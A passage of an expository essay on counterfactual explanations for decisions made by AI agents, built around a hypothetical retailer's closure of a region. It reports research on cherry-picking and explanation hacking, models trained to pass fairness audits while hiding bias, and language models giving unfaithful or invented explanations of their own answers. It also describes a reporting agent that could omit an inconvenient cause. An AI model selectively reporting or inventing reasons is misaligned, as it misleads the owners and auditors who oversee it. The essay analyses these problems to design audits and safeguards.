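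Human approval is also a level, but it supports only the weaker statement that North *might* have stayed open if a person had had to approve the closure. On Lewis's account, "might" requires North to stay open in only some of the closest worlds, and in others the reviewer approves the closure. If we add that the reviewer refuses, we can replace "might" with "would", but then we have said little more than that North would have stayed open if somebody had kept it open. The owner could learn more from evidence about the reviewer, such as how many earlier closures that person had turned down.

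Amgoud and Cooper discuss explainers that guarantee only that some change to the cited features would alter the outcome, without specifying which change. They judge the reasons these explainers give useless to people. That seems too strong for the missing review, since the owner at least learns that nobody had the chance to stop the closure.

Chance adds more alternatives. Suppose the forecasting agent, which runs on a language model, would cut North's stock in only eight runs out of ten given the same week 2 figures. North would then stay open in the other two with nothing changed. If someone rewords the agent's instructions, runs it once and sees North stay open, the rewording may not be the reason. A counterfactual about an agent like this should include how much more often North would have stayed open with the change.

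### How much explanations of one model disagree

Researchers in explainable AI have measured multiplicity in trained models. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each of 40 datasets. They explained 200 predictions per model with ten counterfactual methods, with SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and with Anchors, which finds a rule that is enough to determine the prediction. This produced 192,000 explanations in total.

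In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow earned less than $50,000 a year. Two methods found that a capital gain of $8,614 would have changed the prediction. Another method changed her age to 50 and gave her a much larger capital gain, and another changed her sex, age, education, marital status and place in the family. One method found no counterfactual. By choosing among the methods, an explainer could have left any of the 14 features out of the explanation, or included any except capital losses.

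On average across the datasets, 99.6 per cent of the features were left out by at least one of the ten methods. That figure is so high because a feature counts even if only one method omits it, and one of the methods altered only about 15 per cent of the features. The share of features cited by at least one method is more informative. It was 62 per cent for the random forests and 63 per cent for the neural networks, and it ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent across datasets. The type of model made almost no difference, but the type of method did. Methods that look for realistic alternatives alter more features than those that look only for near ones, so together they cite a wider range of features.

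### When many models fit equally well

The methods in that experiment all explained the same model. But several models are often about equally accurate and still make different predictions for the same individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A counterfactual that is true of one of these models may be false of another.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, describe an applicant whom a model refused credit. The model would have approved her with three credit cards instead of five, with a debt of $1,000 instead of $3,250, or with a savings account and a retirement account. They tested on two credit datasets whether counterfactuals found for one model still held for others of similar accuracy. Two of their methods looked for the smallest change. A third looked for changes that would make the applicant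 resemble real people who get credit. Its counterfactuals held for other models more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes.

In a 2022 conference paper, *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel used three datasets on credit and insurance risk. For each, they trained 1,224 models and kept the best 3 per cent. They also trained 100 copies of the best design that differed only in the random numbers used during training. For 1,000 people per dataset, they compared pairs of models by the three features that mattered most in each model.

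The two models disagreed about these features, or about whether one of them helped or hurt, in more than 35 per cent of cases in every setting, and in more than half of cases in nine of the twelve settings. Even among the copies, they disagreed in 36 to 72 per cent of cases. Models often gave different explanations for the same prediction. These results are for Shapley values, the scores that SHAP uses, rather than counterfactuals, but Brunet and colleagues point out that the nearest counterfactual can shift in the same way.

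One response is to look for a single change that works for every model. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, frames this search as a game. One player proposes a change within a fixed budget. The other gives more weight to the models that still reject the applicant, and the first player proposes again. The goal is to find the change with the best worst-case result across the models. In experiments on one artificial and five real datasets, larger budgets generally helped, but requiring approval from more diverse models could sharply reduce success. There may be no change that satisfies every model, either because the budget is too small or because no applicant would satisfy them all.

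### From classifiers to organizations

The retailer's owner can run the closure software on other numbers, just as these researchers did with their classifiers. But the owner can only estimate how customers would have behaved in other circumstances, and different estimates may fit the records equally well.

Suppose one analyst concludes that each of the three changes reduced North's orders by 15. Another thinks some customers took a week to react to the fee, so the fee reduced orders by 15 in week 1 and 5 more in week 2, and the stock cut reduced them by only 10.

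| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Orders lost to the fee rise | 15 | 20 |
| Orders lost to the stock cut | 15 | 10 |
| Orders lost to the merged routes | 15 | 15 |
| North's orders without the fee rise | 70 | 75 |
| North's orders without the stock cut | 70 | 65 |
| North's orders without the merged routes | 70 | 70 |

Both accounts reproduce North's weekly figures of 85, 70 and 55, but on the second, North would have closed even without the stock cut. South lost only 30 orders to the fee and the routes together, which supports the first analyst unless North's customers care more about price than South's. Until the owner knows which account is right, the safer statements are those about the fee, the routes and the threshold, which hold on both.

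Some of the many counterfactuals proposed to explain an organization's outcome may be false. Brughmans and colleagues write that a counterfactual explanation cannot be wrong, because the change it cites alters the model's output by definition. That is true for a model that anyone can query, but not for an organization.

The percentages don't apply to a firm that closes one region a year either, because they come from methods that search tables of features, and the firm has no such table. But the disagreement has a cause that still applies, which is that when an outcome depends on several things at once, people who measure closeness differently, or who stop at different levels, will give different true answers.

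### Whether multiplicity is a defect

Having many explanations is not a problem if they are all true and the owner can see them all. Wachter and colleagues think that a diverse set will often inform people better than the single closest counterfactual. Brughmans and colleagues take strong disagreement between explanations as a sign that one explanation cannot capture the full complexity of a decision. An owner who hears only about the fee may reverse it and still lose North the next time costs rise. The four statements together show that North could absorb two changes of that size but not three.

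The set of true counterfactuals can become too large to list. Suppose 20 agents had each reduced North's orders by 3. North would have ended with 40, and undoing any 10 of the 20 changes would have saved it. There are 184,756 ways to choose those 10. The phrase "any 10 of the 20" covers them all, but if the changes had differed in size, there might be no such short description.

A more serious problem is that a set of true counterfactuals cannot settle a dispute about why something happened. Suppose the board asks whether to correct the forecasting agent or the closure rule. The forecasting agent's maintainer can point to the fee, the routes and the rule, the rule's maintainer can point to the three agents, and both are telling the truth. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, describe the view of causation behind this as egalitarian. If causation is a matter of counterfactual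 dependence, everything an effect depends on is equally one of its causes. An email goes out because its author pressed "send", and equally because electricity reached the laptop.

A foil such as South shortens the list to the stock cut, but all four items still qualify if the board asks why North closed rather than stayed open. The board may agree on what the closure depended on and still disagree about which of those things ought to have been different. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people do not need the concept of an actual cause to predict or deliberate, and look for its purpose in how norms shape causal judgments. If they are right, the owner can plan the next year from the whole list, and needs to single out one item only for other purposes, such as deciding what to correct.

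A decision can also have many reasons. Board members may all vote for a closure for different reasons, and one person can act on several at once. Brunet and colleagues remark that human decisions, and people's explanations of them, can also fluctuate arbitrarily. Still, there is normally a fact about which considerations moved someone, however hard it is to discover, such as whether Larry went to the barber for the cream soda. There is no such fact to single out the fee rise from the four changes that would have saved North, so anyone who wants a single counterfactual needs a rule for choosing it.

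### Rules for choosing one

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several rules. To apply them to North, suppose the retailer changes its fees almost monthly, its stock levels occasionally, its routes rarely and the threshold never. The owner can change the threshold with one instruction, and the board's standing orders require a person to approve every closure.

| Rule | What it selects for North |
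|---|---|
| Fewest things altered | a four-way tie |
| Smallest change, scaled by usual variation | the fee rise |
| Nearest real case | the stock cut |
| Easiest for the owner to change | the threshold |
| Departure from what is usual | the stock cut |
| Departure from what the board requires | the missing review |
| Stability when the background changes | the existence of the rule |

Sparsity, the preference for altering few things, is the most common rule, but it does not help with North. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish two versions of it. One minimizes the number of alterations, while the other only forbids unnecessary ones. In the case where the marketing agent also withdrew North's advertising, the first version selects only the lower threshold, because no other single alteration saves North. The second version also allows undoing any two of the agents' four changes, which gives seven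 answers in total. An owner who always asks for the fewest alterations will tend to hear about the threshold whenever many small changes add up, since one large alteration to it can offset any number of them.

Measuring closeness requires a scale. The distance that Wachter and colleagues use divides each difference by how much that feature usually varies. At the retailer, this favours changes to the fee, which varies most. The threshold has never varied, so its median absolute deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. If we treat any change to it as infinitely far away, the threshold will never appear in an explanation. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such scales are somewhat arbitrary. In their example, a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's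 data but to $10,000 when scaled by a competitor's, so the two lenders may explain the same refusal differently.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prefer realistic alternatives, which gives another answer. South is the nearest real case of a region that stayed open, so this rule selects the stock cut.

Actionability favours things that the person asking can change. Barocas and colleagues found four assumptions hidden in explanations that cite a few features, and each causes trouble for the owner:

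- **A changed feature corresponds to an action.** "North needed 15 more orders" names nothing that the owner can do. Even "no stock cut" requires loosening the waste limit, which has other effects.
- **The data can supply a common scale.** The data show how often fees and thresholds change, but not what a change would cost the owner.
- **Only this decision matters.** A threshold of 55 would also keep other weak depots open, and the firm would go on paying rent on them.
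- **The system is stable, moves in one direction and has two outcomes.** By next month, the agents may behave differently. More stock may help up to a point and then only spoil. The firm could also have cut North's opening days, which is neither closing it nor leaving it alone.

What is easy to change also depends on who is asking. The owner can rewrite the threshold, but a customer in North could only have ordered more. A list of changeable things also leaves out causes that nobody could have changed. If North's food spoiled faster because the region is hotter, the list would omit the heat, even though it would explain why only North had its stock cut. Barocas and colleagues worry about this in lending, where an explanation that cites what is easiest to change might conceal that a refusal depended largely on race.

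According to Hitchcock and Knobe, norms influence which counterfactuals people find relevant. They use "norm" for both what is usual and what ought to be, and at the retailer the two senses pick out different things. The stock cut is the unusual event, since both regions had the other two changes. But no agent broke an instruction. The only breach is that nobody approved the closure, and that supports only "North might have stayed open". If the manager of South had improperly lowered North's waste limit, selecting counterfactuals by norms would pick out her action, as an owner would want. This works less well in an organization where something unacceptable has become normal.

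A counterfactual is stable if it would still hold in somewhat different circumstances. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* gives an example from Lewis. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would very likely kill them whatever the weather or their income, so the causal relation is relatively stable. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, claims that people tend to regard highly sensitive, or unstable, causal claims as defective or nonstandard. Experiments in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* support this claim. People were more willing to accept causal and explanatory claims about stable relationships than about unstable ones, even when the relationships were equally strong.

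If North had started with fewer than 115 orders, the three changes would still have closed it. Undoing one of them, or lowering the threshold to 55, would have saved it only if it had started with at least 100. All four of these single changes are therefore fragile, since none would have worked if North had started with 99. Undoing two of the three changes would have worked from 85 orders up, so the more stable counterfactual is less sparse. Similarly, in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the counterfactuals that survived a switch of model required more change from the applicant.

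Having no automatic rule is the most stable alternative, because the software would then not have closed North at any number of orders. This is useful to an owner who wants to prevent the next closure. It is also the least specific answer, since it would be the same for any region the software closed, and it doesn't explain how North lost 45 orders in three weeks.

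## How the choice of counterfactual can be manipulated

The owner of the retailer will probably leave the search for counterfactuals to a manager or an AI agent, who will write a report on the closure of North. The writer may have a stake in the answer. Suppose the writer is a reporting agent, the same team maintains it and the forecasting agent, and the team would prefer the owner not to hear about the stock cut. Suppose also that the firm has a third region, West, which had the fee rise and the stock cut but kept its old routes, and stayed open with 70 orders. The team can then play down or omit the stock cut through any of four choices.

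| What the team chooses | How it chooses | What the owner hears |
|---|---|---|
| the counterfactual | picks another true one from the list | North would have stayed open if its routes had not merged |
| the selection rule | adopts "smallest change, scaled by usual variation" | North would have stayed open without the fee rise |
| the model | uses the second analyst's estimates | North would have closed even without the stock cut |
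| the foil | compares North with West | North closed rather than West because its routes merged |

Only the statement that depends on the choice of model could be false, and South's orders already give the owner some evidence against it. The other three are true, and checking them will not reveal that anything is missing.

### Cherry-picking by the provider's own rule

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, found no precise definition of cherry-picking in earlier work and supplied one. It starts from an explanation specification, which consists of a set of trained models F, a set of explanation methods M, and a utility function u that scores each counterfactual for a given case. For a case x, the admissible explanations are all those that some method in M produces for some model in F:

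E(x) = { m(f, x) : f in F, m in M }

These explanations are ranked by u, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Under this formula, a provider who reports any explanation other than the one ranked first has cherry-picked, whatever their motive, though in ordinary use the word implies that the provider chose the explanation because it suited them.

In their first example, Bob uses a model to decide on loans and has said he prefers explanations that change fewer features. The model rejects Alice. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. That counterfactual changes one feature instead of two, so by his own rule Bob should have reported it. Alice never learns that the model uses gender, and because the advice worked,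 she has no reason to suspect it.

Bob could protect himself by choosing his rule after looking at the candidate counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues show this with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Five counterfactuals would get her the loan.

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
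| B | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The best explanation is A if the rule is to change as few features as possible, which reveals that gender matters, but C if the rule is to minimize distance, which leaves gender unchanged. The distance here is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, with income and age scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the cases listed and a switch of gender or job type counted as 1. A therefore scores √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 and C scores √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025. Each includes one switch of category, so the small differences in income and age determine which score is lower.

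Minimizing distance is a standard rule, and an auditor who hears only about that rule will find that Bob followed it. Hinns and colleagues use "omittance" for withholding part of the real specification. Bob may omit the rule he actually used, or a model or method that he tried and dropped. The retailer's reporting team would commit omittance if it looked through the list and only then announced that it measures changes by their usual variation.

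This definition leaves out the foil because a loan model has only two outputs. An owner can compare a closure with many things, so an organization that explains itself has more freedom to choose the comparison than Bob has.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch Bob. They trained a random forest on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, and generated counterfactuals with DiCE, a widely used program whose random choices are fixed by a number called a seed. They ran it with ten seeds, which gave up to ten candidates per person. Bob avoided any candidate that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had his code, his model, his seeds and the rule he claimed to follow.

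Whether the auditor could detect a discrepancy depended on the rule Bob claimed to follow. When Bob claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could see from ten cases that some of his explanations were not the nearest. The auditor found no discrepancy in the same ten cases when Bob claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, although a better explanation existed in 8 of the first 100 cases. Counting changes produces many ties, so Bob could usually find an explanation that had equally few changes and did not mention sex.

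An auditor who does not know the seeds is in a weaker position, because the scores also vary by chance. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the search could change the sensitive features. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average and so looked better. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and narrowing the search can keep it from making unnecessary changes. A good score therefore doesn't show that the search was free to change the sensitive features. These figures come from one dataset and mostly from one setting of DiCE, which only weakly favors changing few features. A more thorough search method might make the restriction harder to hide.

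An auditor who has only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues prove that it is undetectable if there are no restrictions on the models, the methods or the rule. Some model and method would produce any given explanation, so every possible explanation is admissible. To clear Bob, the auditor would have to show that none of them ranks higher than Bob's, and no finite procedure can do that in general.

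Restrictions help because they rule out some reports. Suppose Bob says his model is linear, but his explanations together imply that being a man helps applicants below €50,000 and hurts those above it. No linear model of income and gender behaves like that, so he has misreported something. Similarly, an owner who knows the retailer's closure rule can reject any report that implies a different threshold.

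### Models chosen or built for their explanations

An explainer who controls the model can also change how it is trained. In an early demonstration, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to pass a fairness check that compares how much people in two groups would have to change to get a better outcome. They used German credit records, with women as the protected group, and data on crime in US communities, with mostly black communities as the protected group.

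The networks looked fair on the original data. In one case, the average cost of a better outcome was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other. But after a slight, fixed alteration to the other group's data, the same search found changes that cost only 1.8, about a twentieth as much. Across the other seven combinations of dataset and search method, the cost fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5. In one illustration, the alteration added half a year to a man's age. A lender with such a model could offer men an easier route to a loan and still pass the fairness check. The models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

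Slack and colleagues found three partial defences: starting the search from a slightly randomized point, searching over fewer features, and using a smaller model. The smaller model reduced accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent in the version they report. Their results apply to methods that improve a counterfactual step by step and can get stuck at a poor answer, unlike an exhaustive search.

Someone who wants a convenient explanation can look for an honest model that gives it instead of building a dishonest one. In *X-Hacking*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues studied analysts who try many models of similar accuracy and report the one whose explanation they like. They named this after p-hacking, the practice of rerunning an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. According to the 2024 full text, *X Hacking*, X-hacking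 uses only defensible decisions, meaning those the analyst could plausibly justify.

Software that builds models automatically makes this easy. In experiments, a guided search reached the desired explanation about three times as fast as random sampling, for features whose explanations could be manipulated. Datasets were more vulnerable when their features carried overlapping information. The experiments tested SHAP-type scores of a feature's importance, not counterfactuals. But the retailer's records have the same weakness, because the three changes came in successive weeks and more than one estimate of their effects fits the figures. A team could generate hundreds of estimates and submit one in which the stock cut made no difference.

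Sharma and colleagues suggest checking whether an explanation is unusual among those from equally good models. This check would expose the team if most estimates of the stock cut's effect were large. Sharma and colleagues add that inexperienced or hurried analysts can X-hack without meaning to, so an unusual explanation does not prove bad faith.

### Advice that steers people

A provider can also mislead people by telling them only what they could do differently. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Many researchers would recommend giving the second counterfactual, since nobody can become younger. But this hides the main ground for the refusal, which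 the applicant might have been able to challenge, and makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility.

Their other example is a fire that spreads fast through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. Tenants could act on this advice in their next apartment, but it would be absurd as an explanation.

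Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use "explanation hacking" to mean a motivated search through the many counterfactuals available. A company can give different people different counterfactuals, which may even be mutually exclusive. Suppose the retailer tells the owner that a threshold of 55 would have saved North, tells the pricing agent's maintainers that the old fee would have, and tells customers that 15 more orders a week would have. Each group hears about something it could have changed. If South's manager got North's waste limit lowered so that North would close, none of them will find out from these explanations.

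This can happen without the company intending it. Advisers on explainable AI often recommend fitting explanations to what each audience wants, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think this makes hacking more likely. They recommend looking for the core factors behind a decision, whether or not anyone can change them. They admit there is no settled way to separate core factors from peripheral ones, and suggest looking for features that matter across many decisions. For the retailer, that would pick out the closure rule, which plays a part in every closure, but it would be a poor way to find the lowered waste limit, which mattered only once.

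### Agents that explain their own behaviour

If the owner asks an agent what would have made it act differently, selection is not the only problem, because the agent may not know. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on three simple tasks: predicting whether a person has a high income, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could get each model's prediction on every one and see exactly where its answer changed. They then asked each model to alter a case so that it would have predicted the opposite, and gave the altered case to the same model in a new session.

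| | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Share that changed the prediction (income task) | 97% | 36% |
| Share that matched the nearest counterfactual (all tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

Without further instructions, the models gave counterfactuals that changed the prediction but altered the input much more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most changes were too small to alter the prediction. The forecasting agent's answers could fail in the same two ways. The agent would certainly not have cut North's stock if no food had spoiled, but the owner can't learn from this how close the decision was. A claim that slightly less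 waste would have prevented the cut would be informative if true, but it may well be false.

This seems to be partly because the models did not try to predict their own behaviour. Thirty reasoning traces from one model contained careful calculations of distance but no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. Instructing the model to predict its own answer raised the share of valid counterfactuals only from 21 to 23 per cent.

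The newest of those models date from early 2025, and later work is more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and short inference problems to reverse their own verdicts. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. However, these were open models from older families, and the study did not look for the nearest possible edit. The most useful finding for an owner is that asking a model to first identify the key evidence for its verdict made its edits smaller and matched them to what human annotators had marked as important, but fewer of the edits changed the verdict, so they were less accurate as explanations.

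In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied the ordinary explanations that 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave for their answers. Five other language models predicted what each model would answer in similar cases, with and without its explanation. The explanations closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. Between 5 and 15 per cent were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

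Researchers disagree on whether an agent knows anything about itself that an outsider could not learn. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The training worked, but a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so they found no sign of privileged access. They also trained models to explain their behaviour freely, but these explanations made strong readers' predictions worse, because they included confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

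### Whether reasons are any safer

Someone who prefers counterfactuals can rightly reply that reasons are just as easy to invent, and could also argue that a counterfactual can at least be checked. In one case described by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have sounded reasonable to anyone who saw only the original case.

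The same example supports the second half of the reply, because a counterfactual test exposed the invented reason. It also shows that reasons can be checked, though someone has to work out which cases to try. Such tests can be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of an automated investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments on one model's behaviour, at about $1 to $2.

A provider could also make a bad explanation look harmless by choosing the follow-up questions used to test it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's answers to such questions. The measured improvement may be close to zero if people could already predict those answers without the explanation.

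A more basic limit is that checking can show whether a counterfactual is true, but not whether the provider passed over a better one. Bob's advice to Alice would have survived any test, and so would what the reporting team told the owner about the fee and the routes. Checking therefore works against false counterfactuals, including most of the bad ones that language models give about themselves, because one well-chosen test can refute an invented reason. It fails against cherry-picked counterfactuals because they are true, and to expose them somebody has to find what the provider left out.

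### Safeguards

The owner could settle the selection rule and the foils before there is anything to explain, so that the reporting team could not switch rules after seeing the list. Hinns and colleagues recommend that whole sectors, such as banking, agree on shared standards for this, since their definition assumes a sound specification that nobody adjusts to suit the outcome. For the foils, the owner could require every report to compare an outcome with the most similar unit that fared differently, with the same unit in the previous period, and with what the board's instructions called for. The team could still mention West, but not as a replacement for South.

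A fixed rule still leaves a choice if it produces ties. "Fewest things altered" gave a four-way tie for North, and whoever breaks the tie decides what the owner hears. It would be better to require the explanation to include all the tied answers. Principals can also have reasons to prefer a flattering account, as when a minister has to defend an agency in parliament. If the explanation is for people outside the organization, someone other than the principal should have a say in the rule.

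A separate party with no stake in the forecasting agent could run the search. This removes the motive for hiding the stock cut, but the separate party would still depend on the organization's records and estimates. To avoid relying on those estimates, it would have to estimate customer behavior itself or consider many estimates that fit the records equally well. It may also miss relevant information if agents know more about themselves than outsiders can learn. The simplest solution is probably to let the agents suggest counterfactuals and have the separate party test them and look for others.

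Opposed parties have a stronger incentive to look for a better counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues point out that finding one is enough to prove cherry-picking, whereas clearing a provider can require scoring every admissible explanation. The pricing agent's maintainers do not want to be blamed for North, so they would quickly find the stock cut. But "better" has no meaning without an agreed rule for comparing counterfactuals, and the two teams would exchange true statements without settling the dispute.

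Opposed searches can still miss a cause if neither party has a reason to raise it. For example, both teams might be happy to blame a closure rule whose author left years ago, and neither might mention that nobody reviewed the closure. The owner could assign someone to argue against each rule and each missing step, as well as each agent. Hinns and colleagues did not test opposed searches, so the case for them rests on the argument that finding one omission is much easier than showing there are none.

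Finally, the owner could insist on results that others can reproduce. Hinns and colleagues ask providers to disclose their settings, their seeds and the number of steps their search took, and they want a policy, not the provider, to fix the seeds. Others can then rerun the search to check that the stated procedure yields the reported explanation, but they can't tell whether the provider ran other searches, because a provider could try 50 seeds and disclose one. An AI-run organization could do better than Bob by automatically logging every search its agents make, including those whose results they discard, though this would help only if nobody could run searches outside the log.

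Reproducible results also need enough cases to compare. If 8 per cent of a provider's explanations break the stated rule, as in Bob's audit, a random sample of 10 has a 43 per cent chance of containing none of them, and the sample must include at least 36 explanations to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The retailer makes enough stock and pricing decisions to draw such a sample. But it closes perhaps one region a year, so the owner would have to judge closures mainly by relying on rules fixed in advance and on people with an interest in finding what the report omits.

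## Testing counterfactuals by re-running AI agents

An owner can sometimes test a counterfactual claim about an AI agent by running the agent again, instead of relying on somebody's account. Suppose someone claims that the forecasting agent would have left North's stock alone if its waste limit had been slightly higher. The agent works from instructions, messages and data that a computer can store, so the owner can restore them as they stood in week 2, raise only the waste limit and run the agent again. A counterfactual tested in this way is an executed counterfactual. If a human planner had cut the stock, the owner could only ask her, and she would answer already knowing that North had closed.

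The usual alternative to re-running the agent is to give a language model, usually called a judge, the record of what happened and ask it which step was to blame. This takes less compute, and it is possible even when only the record survives, which is often the case. But the judge can only guess how a run that never took place would have ended.

### The decisive step

Both approaches need a definition of the step they are looking for. Much of the field uses the one that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* for teams of AI agents that fail at a task. An agent's mistaken action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps the same, makes the team succeed. The decisive step is the earliest such error, which makes it the first but-for cause among the agents' actions.

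Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Who Broke the System?* that the same agents carry on as usual after the corrected step. For the retailer, suppose the "correct" action is to leave things as they were. Undoing any one of the three changes would have left North with 70 orders, so all three are decisive, and the definition selects the earliest, the fee rise. If the logistics agent had merged the routes in week 1 and the pricing agent had raised the fee in week 3, North would still have closed, but the definition would select the merged routes.

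If the marketing agent also withdraws North's advertising, no agent's action is decisive, because North still closes when the owner undoes any one of them. If the record counts the software closing the region as a step, that is the only decisive step, and the owner learns only that North closed because the software closed it.

When no single correction is enough, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This doesn't help with North, because each of the four changes lost 15 orders.

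The definition also assumes that a correct action exists, which is reasonable for the questions with known answers that Zhang and colleagues studied. But none of the retailer's agents made a mistake by the standards of its own task, and "correct" could mean many things. If the pricing agent had made delivery free instead of keeping the old fee, North might have gained enough orders to survive the other three changes.

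An undecided outcome can therefore have a decisive step that nobody would call a decision, or no decisive step at all. A tool built on this definition may name an agent anyway. Xia and colleagues prompt their judge to "decide one single agent in your mind" if no agent made an obvious mistake. If such a tool named the pricing agent, an owner could easily think that agent had decided to close North. It would be better to ask for every decisive step, and for the smallest combinations of changes if there is none. An empty list of decisive steps means that correcting any one agent would not have been enough.

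### Reading the record

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for naming the step 14.2 per cent. On records of at most ten steps, judges that did not know the right answer to the task found the step in 14 to 17 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent expected from random guessing. On the longest records, accuracy fell almost to zero. The judges did better when their answers were combined across many failures, and correctly identified which agent in one team failed most often. An owner could use this to decide which agent to examine first.

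Those judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and later work has improved on them. In AgentLocate, a method from Xia and colleagues, a judge proposes which agent and step caused a failure, three evaluators review the proposal, and the judge then trains on their comments. With a small open model as the judge, it named the right agent in 69 per cent of failures from automatically assembled teams and the right step in 38 per cent. For a hand-built team with much longer records, the figures were 62.5 and 17 per cent. The test sets were small, and getting one more failure right or wrong would shift either figure for the hand-built team by about four points.

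AgentLocate does not run the counterfactual either, but has a judge reason about whether a correction would have reversed the failure. Xia and colleagues found that the methods often blamed agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. At the retailer, a judge with this tendency would probably blame the logistics agent, whose change came just before the closure.

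The labels are doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In the other five, more than one agent was at fault. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53 per cent of the clear cases but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. If a team of agents has failed in several places, a low score may mean that there is no single correct answer.

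### Running the agents again

Ma and colleagues responded by testing repairs instead of looking for the single step responsible for a failure. Their program splits a failed run into separate attempts and has a language model propose a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or message at that point, restores what came before and lets the agents continue. This turned 18 per cent of failures into successes on one set of web tasks, 28 per cent on a set of general questions, and 49 per cent on mathematics problems with a different agent framework. It also confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the proposed explanations and left the rest unsettled.

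A successful repair shows that a different message would have led to success, but not that the original message was a mistake, because the new one may contain help that the agent never had. This matters to an owner who wants to know who was at fault for a closure, but matters little to one who wants to prevent another.

Chance can also make a repair look successful. *CausalFlow*, by Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), treats a step as responsible if any of several proposed corrections to it leads to success. If North would close in 80 per cent of unchanged re-runs, five re-runs with ineffective corrections would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of keeping it open at least once. A rule that counts any success therefore needs a comparison with unchanged re-runs.

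Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, bases his method on this variation. His program keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the agent decide one step again and continue to the end, and repeats this many times. It then measures how much less often the bad outcome occurs. It can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the agent's history or swap the model.

Suppose that each of the retailer's three agents makes its change in 80 per cent of re-runs, whatever the others do:

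| Step decided afresh | Chance that North closes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| the fee rise (week 1) | 51% | 49 points |
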